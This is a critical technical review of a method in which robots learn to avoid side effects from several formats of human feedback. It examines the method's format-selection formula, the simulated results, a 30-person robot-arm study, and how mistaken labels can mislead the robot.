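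Fitting a rationality level helps a robot model the noise in its labels, but a robot with no labels from anywhere near a vase still has to extrapolate from the labels it has. Missing features cause a similar problem. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the robot's state, the robot couldn't tell harmful pushes from harmless ones.

Their robot also weighs harm against the task differently. It first finds the best plan for the task, then minimises harm among plans that are worse than that one by no more than a fixed *slack*. When a harmless plan existed, the slack needed to reach it was typically no more than 15% of the task's cost. The designer doesn't have to decide how many steps avoiding a given harm is worth, but the robot will use the whole slack for even a tiny reduction in harm. With a slack of 4 steps, the robot will take a 4-step detour to avoid a scratch as readily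 as to avoid breaking a vase.

### Choosing the states and then the format

Adaptive feedback selection spreads its questions over different kinds of state:

1. It groups states by their features. In the vase test, the three groups are floor without a vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on hard floor.
2. It gives each group a share of the next batch of questions, based on how far the robot's earlier predictions there were from the feedback. Every group gets at least one question, and the robot picks states at random within each group.
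3. It chooses one format for the whole batch.
4. It asks the person, adds the new labels and retrains the classifier.
5. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out or the predictions are close enough to the labels.

The 2026 version measures how wrong a prediction was by comparing the share of each label among a state's actions before and after feedback, using the KL divergence of the new shares from the old ones. For example, if the robot predicted that all four actions were harmless and the feedback marks one as severe, the shares change from (1, 0, 0) to (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is infinite in this case because the robot gave severe harm a share of zero, so an implementation has to add a small constant.

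A more serious problem is that the shares don't record which action has which label. If the robot predicts that moving left breaks the vase when moving right does, the shares still match and the divergence is zero, so the robot has no reason to ask about that state again.

The rule for choosing a format $f$ is

$$f^*=\arg\max_f\;\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the person answers in that format, $C(f)$ is the cost to them, $V_f$ is what Anand and Saisubramanian call the information gain, $t$ is the round, and $n_f$ is how often the robot has received that format. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received.

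They write that the rule selects the format with the most information, but both versions of the formula divide by $V_f$. Suppose two formats each cost 1 and always get an answer, with gains of 0.1 and 0.5. The first term is 10 for the format with the smaller gain and 2 for the other, so the rule favours the less informative format. The term is also undefined at the start, when every $V_f$ is 0. Multiplying by $V_f$ instead would match their description.

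But the division may be correct and the name "information gain" wrong. The method computes $V_f$ by comparing the labels with the classifier's predictions after it has trained on those labels, and Anand and Saisubramanian note that this comparison measures how well the robot learned from the feedback. A small $V_f$ would then mean that the classifier reproduces the labels well, so dividing by it favours formats the robot learns from easily.

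The choice matters when people make mistakes. Contradictory labels are hard for a classifier to reproduce, so they keep $V_f$ high. A rule that multiplies by $V_f$ would keep sending the robot back to the noisiest format, while one that divides by it would steer the robot away. Neither would detect a person who makes the same mistake every time. The stopping rule has the same weakness, because it compares predictions with the collected labels, which may be wrong. (The loop condition printed in the 2026 version also has this test the wrong way round.)

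The rule can also waste questions. Every request counts against the robot, but $n_f$ includes only the answered ones. Until the person first answers in a given format, the second term stays very large, so the robot may keep asking for that format. If the person provides it 10% of the time, the robot would need ten requests on average to get one answer.

### Results in four simulated domains

The 2024 version uses four domains. In *navigation*, a robot crosses a city where driving over grass counts as mild harm and driving over grass with puddles counts as severe harm. In *vase*, it has to break some vases to reach its goal. In *push*, it moves a box through hazard zones and can avoid harm by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1. In the Atari game *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and being hit counts as severe harm. The *Freeway* feedback consists of recorded human demonstrations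 and eye movements. In the other three domains, simulated people provide the feedback.

Anand and Saisubramanian compared their adaptive selection method with a robot that ignores side effects and an oracle that knows the true penalties. Three other baselines choose the format that takes the person the least effort, choose the format the person is most likely to provide, or use adaptive selection with random states. A final baseline, the method of Ghosal and colleagues, chooses formats using the person's inferred rationality. Adaptive selection caused no more harm than the best learning baseline. The table shows each robot's task cost, excluding harm.

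| Robot | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Infers rationality | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive selection, 2024 | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive selection, 2026 | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method avoids harm without much effect on the task. That is fair for *push*, but in *navigation* the 2026 robot's cost was 79% higher than that of the robot that ignored side effects and 26% higher than the oracle's. It probably avoided some harm that wasn't worth avoiding. On *Freeway*, which the 2026 version leaves out, the oracle's cost was 3,760. The 2024 robot's was less than half that, at 1,727, while the rationality-based robot's was 71,717.

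In the 2024 version, they also tested formats alone and in pairs:

- Corrections worked best alone, avoiding harm with the least feedback in the domains tested. They label many safe actions as severe, but they always leave the robot one action marked as safe, which may be why the errors did little damage.
- Approval needed many more samples, with or without severity ratings. Combining the two kinds of approval didn't solve this, but adding corrections to either one helped considerably.
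- Ranking was weak alone and better with corrections.
- Demo-action mismatch depended on the order. In *push*, using it before corrections gave a lower penalty on a small budget. In *vase*, it worked better after corrections.

No fixed order was best in both domains, which supports letting the robot choose as it learns. The robot could also stop early. In the 2026 version, stopping when predictions matched the labels gave about the same penalty as using the full budget of 400.

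### Thirty people and a robot arm

In the 2026 study, 30 people aged 18 to 72 taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting obstacles. They first practised four types of feedback (approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrations), and rated how much effort each type took and how likely they would be to answer with it. The robot used these ratings for $C(f)$ and $\psi(f)$. Each person then taught the robot under four conditions, in varying order.

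| Condition | Mean penalty | Standard error | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Infers rationality | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive selection, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 |
| Adaptive selection, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 |

The study gives good evidence that choosing both states and formats helps, since dropping either choice nearly tripled the penalty. The evidence that adaptive selection beats the rationality-based robot is much weaker. Anand and Saisubramanian report no significance test for that difference, but their figures are enough to calculate one. The rationality-based robot scored exactly 5 with every person, so the standard error of the difference is also 1.21. The difference is 1.17, which is less than one standard error (p = 0.34).

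Adaptive selection was also less consistent. Its mean penalty was 3.83 with a standard error of 1.21, so at least one person's robot must have had a penalty of about 15, three times that of the rationality-based robot. The workload difference between the two methods wasn't significant either. People rated adaptive selection as more competent than its two reduced versions, but about as competent as the rationality-based robot.

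### Why these results don't show that noise is harmless

Adaptive selection ignores noise, and in simulation it caused less harm than a robot that models noise. It would be easy to conclude that a designer can skip the rationality levels, but the simulations couldn't test this. The simulated person chooses an action $a'$ with probability

$$P(a'\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a'))}{\sum_{a\in A^*}\exp(Q(s,a))},$$

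where $A^*$ contains only the safe actions. This is the Boltzmann model at $\beta=1$ with every harmful option removed from the choice set. The person may pick a slower safe action but never a harmful one when a safe one exists, so the robot never has to recover from the kind of mistake that a rationality level is meant to handle.

The rationality-based robot also seems to have lost for a different reason. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute its side effects to a reward that didn't fully capture the penalties for mild and severe harm. The task costs support this, because in *vase* its cost was only 1.4 higher than that of the robot that ignored side effects, while the oracle's was 18.5 higher. It apparently learned penalties that were too small to justify a detour. Adaptive selection started with penalties of the right size, because the simulations scored harm with the same 0, 5 and 10 that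 the method assigns to its labels. A fairer comparison would give both robots the same penalty scale and a person who sometimes approves harmful actions.

The arm study used real people, who could make mistakes. It defined which collisions counted as mild or severe, so the researchers could have checked people's answers against that definition, but the article reports no error rates for the formats. The article also still assumes that feedback is accurate and leaves biased feedback to future work.

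### One wrong approval

Suppose a vase stands on a hard floor, where breaking it is severe and carries a penalty equal to 10 steps. The robot asks about the step that would break it, and the person clicks "approve" by mistake, so the method labels the step harmless. If the robot has no other labels for steps like this, the classifier predicts a penalty of 0 for all of them. The robot then breaks the vase instead of taking the 4-step detour, for a regret of 6, and does the same in every room with a vase on a hard floor.

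More labels help only if the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones, because the classifier roughly follows the majority among states with the same features. Asking about the same step again doesn't add a label, because the data hold only one for each action in each state, and a second answer replaces the first.

A designer could instead give each format an error rate and let the robot compute the probability of harm. Each label multiplies the odds of harm by

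$$\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{harmful},f)}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{safe},f)}.$$

Suppose approvals are wrong 20% of the time and corrections 5% of the time, and the robot initially considers the step equally likely to be harmless or severe. The person mistakenly approves the step, corrects the robot when it later tries the same kind of step, and then mistakenly approves it again.

| Answers so far | Penalty from the majority label | Probability of severe harm | Expected penalty |
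|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong approval | 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Then a correction | 0 or 10 (tie) | 83% | 8.3 |
| Then another wrong approval | 0 | 54% | 5.4 |

After the first mistake, both robots would break the vase. After all three answers, the robot that follows the majority still breaks it. The robot that uses error rates takes the detour because its expected penalty is above 4. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If both approvals had the same cause, the probability of harm should stay at 83%.

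The rates should also include errors caused by the labelling rules. If one of four actions is harmful, an accurate person's rankings always produce a severe label for the harmful action, but they also produce one for any given safe action a third of the time. A severe label from a ranking therefore only triples the odds that an action is harmful. For corrections, the robot could label only the action it tried and the replacement.

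A designer can estimate the rates by asking people about actions whose harm is already known, as when calibrating rationality levels. Mild and severe harm probably need separate rates, because under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=0.2$, someone who expects a harmless action has a 12% chance of mistakenly approving a harm of 10 and a 27% chance of mistakenly approving a harm of 5.

Error rates would also change which format the robot requests. If harm and no harm are equally likely, an accurate answer in either format gives 1 bit of information, so a robot that assumes accurate feedback would request whichever takes less effort to give. With error rates of 20% for approvals and 5% for corrections, an approval gives 0.28 bits and a correction gives 0.71, so the correction is the better request if it takes less than about 2.6 times as much effort.
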